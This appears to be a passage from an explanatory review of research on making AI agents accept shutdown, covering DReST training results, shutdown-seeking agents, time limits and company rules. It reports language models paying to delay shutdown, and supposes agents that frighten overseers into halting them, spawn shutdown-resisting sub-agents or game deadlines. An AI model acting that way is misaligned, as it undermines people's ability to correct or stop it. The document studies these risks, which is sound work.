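Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to collect coins on grids where a button delays shutdown. They measured how randomly the agents chose between run lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for an even split. On new grids, agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0, while those trained with a DReST reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. A score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79% of the time. The DReST agents also collected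 74% of the coins available in the run length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents.

The first results with language models were less reliable. The October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents* attributes them partly to the order of the options. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with bigger models and randomly ordered options. They trained four models on 2,048 prompts. Every prompt offered a choice of when to shut down, and most also offered a choice of how well to do the task.

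They then tested whether the models would accept a lower score to delay shutdown, a choice the training had not covered. In one prompt, a legal summary would score 3 points after an early shutdown, which was 65% likely, or 9 points after a late one. The model could write a script that cut the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but the summary would then score only 1 or 7 points. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score at both shutdown times, so a neutral agent would not write it.

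The table compares DReST with otherwise identical training that used an ordinary reward:

| Model | Randomness of choice, ordinary reward | Randomness of choice, DReST | Paid to delay shutdown, ordinary reward | Paid to delay shutdown, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94% | 75% |

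DReST made the models choose between run lengths at random, but in most of their answers they still gave something up to delay shutdown. It had a larger effect when the delay brought only a small gain, reducing the share of such answers by 17 to 27 percentage points. In that test, the rates for Qwen and Granite fell below 50%, which added randomness alone would not explain. The models still took the action in at least 95% of answers when it improved the result at one shutdown time without worsening the result at the other.

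In all these answers, the models said what they would choose in imaginary tasks. They had no work in progress and no real halt to resist. The researchers plan to test agents that use computers.

Hudson objects that a neutral agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as a certainty. The agent considers how well it would do at each possible run length and ignores how likely each length is. After the director orders a halt, the invoice agent might have a 1% chance of running for another four hours, yet it could give its plans for those hours as much weight as the ledger entry it should make before it stops.

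A reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that the preferences Thornley proposes do not by themselves prevent an agent from creating sub-agents that resist shutdown. But a neutral agent would not give anything up to keep the sub-agents secret, so people would probably notice them.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with that of the off-switch game. A person sends the agent a shutdown instruction along with their preferences about the task, and the preferences about shutdown and about the task should not depend on each other.

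### Agents that aim to stop

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose an agent whose final goal is its own shutdown. It would do useful work because people agreed to shut it down afterwards. If it gained control of its off switch, it would shut itself down. This would be a warning that it had become capable of escaping human control.

The agent may find a faster way to get shut down than doing the job. Suppose a shutdown is worth 100 points to the invoice agent, and each hour of delay reduces that value by 10%. At invoice 217, the remaining work takes about 4.6 hours, so a shutdown at the end is worth 62 points. Frightening the director into ordering one within minutes is worth nearly 100. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this kind of manipulation, which Soares and colleagues had warned about, is not so serious a problem.

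Willingness to shut down eventually is also a weak guarantee. The definition in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) allows an agent to resist for a while, or to influence the decision improperly, as long as it shuts down later. An agent processing invoices could finish the whole batch before halting and still meet that definition.

A time limit is a milder version of the idea. If the invoice agent's goal covers only the first ten hours, it has no reason to keep running in the eleventh. But it could still gain by resisting a halt in the sixth. Its goal also gives no weight to anything that happens after the tenth. Pardo and colleagues also trained their hopping robot for a fixed time while showing it how much time remained. At the end, it learned to throw itself forward and fall to gain distance. An invoice agent that earned points for payments but not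 for ledger entries might use its last minute to send one more payment.

### Rules for the model to learn

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training them, asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or shut down their AI systems. Claude should comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause or to stop an action. It may object openly, but should not resist through deception, sabotage or escape. The reason the constitution gives is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it.

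The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bars models from adopting self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own. It also requires an agent's agreed scope of work to include a time or condition at which the agent will end its work unless the user renews the task. For the invoice agent, this could be the end of the tenth hour. By default, the Model Spec gives no authority to instructions inside documents or tool results, so an order to halt hidden in an invoice should not stop the agent.

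Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 puts human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The code would require Microsoft's models to accept shutdown and to leave a task unfinished if they could complete it only by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

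Unlike a change to the reward, a written rule can specify how the agent should stop, whom it should obey and when it may object. But training a model on a rule does not guarantee that the model will follow it. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, some Claude models obeyed stop requests far more reliably than others, although the same constitution presumably covers them all. Clearer prompts have also greatly changed how often models comply, so a model may behave well in a test more because of the prompt than because of its training. To measure a rule's effect, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with the rule and one without, and give both the same stop requests.

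### What acceptance costs

Thorstad argues that some of these methods reduce performance too much, and uses DReST as an example. Suppose the invoice agent can choose between a five-hour run that pays 200 invoices and a ten-hour run that pays 400. An agent that chooses each run half the time pays 300 on average, a quarter fewer than one that always chooses the longer run. If the longer run could pay 4,000, the loss would be almost half. Yet the agent would still get the maximum score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare each run only with the best one of the same length.

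Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that you should keep the money because you will be better off with it whether or not you go to jail. The argument leaves out the fact that paying makes jail less likely, just as the agent's reasoning leaves out how its choices affect how long it can work.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, so the DReST agents' higher scores on the grids do not answer Thorstad's objection. The researchers' finding that DReST needs little or no extra training does not answer it either, because it does not show how well the agents work after training.

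A better reply is that agents seldom choose how long they run. When other people decide, or the length is uncertain, Thornley argues that a neutral agent will do good work whatever the length. If the company has decided on a ten-hour run, neutrality doesn't make the agent less useful. It does when the agent could get more time and put it to good use. In the legal summary example, declining to write the script reduces the expected score from 5.5 to 5.1, or about 7%. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested how useful neutral agents are in practice.

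Other methods appear to have smaller drawbacks. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the corrigibility transformation does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests a halt, though the experiments cover only small grids and prompts. In the off-switch game, deferring to a competent person improves the result, but the game leaves out the time spent waiting for an answer.

Thorstad argues more broadly that how much is worth giving up to make agents accept a halt depends on how likely they are to resist. If an agent cares about people's wishes, clear requests with good reasons may be enough. Thornley intends the method as a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goals, which might not care about the reasons. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to train reliably than good values, because a developer can easily observe how long a run lasts and reward it accurately,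 but nobody has yet tested this.

For the invoice run, the company could limit the drawbacks of neutrality by managing the run's length itself. If the bank is slow and the run needs an eleventh hour, a neutral agent would not use any resources to get it, so somebody at the company would have to notice and extend the run.
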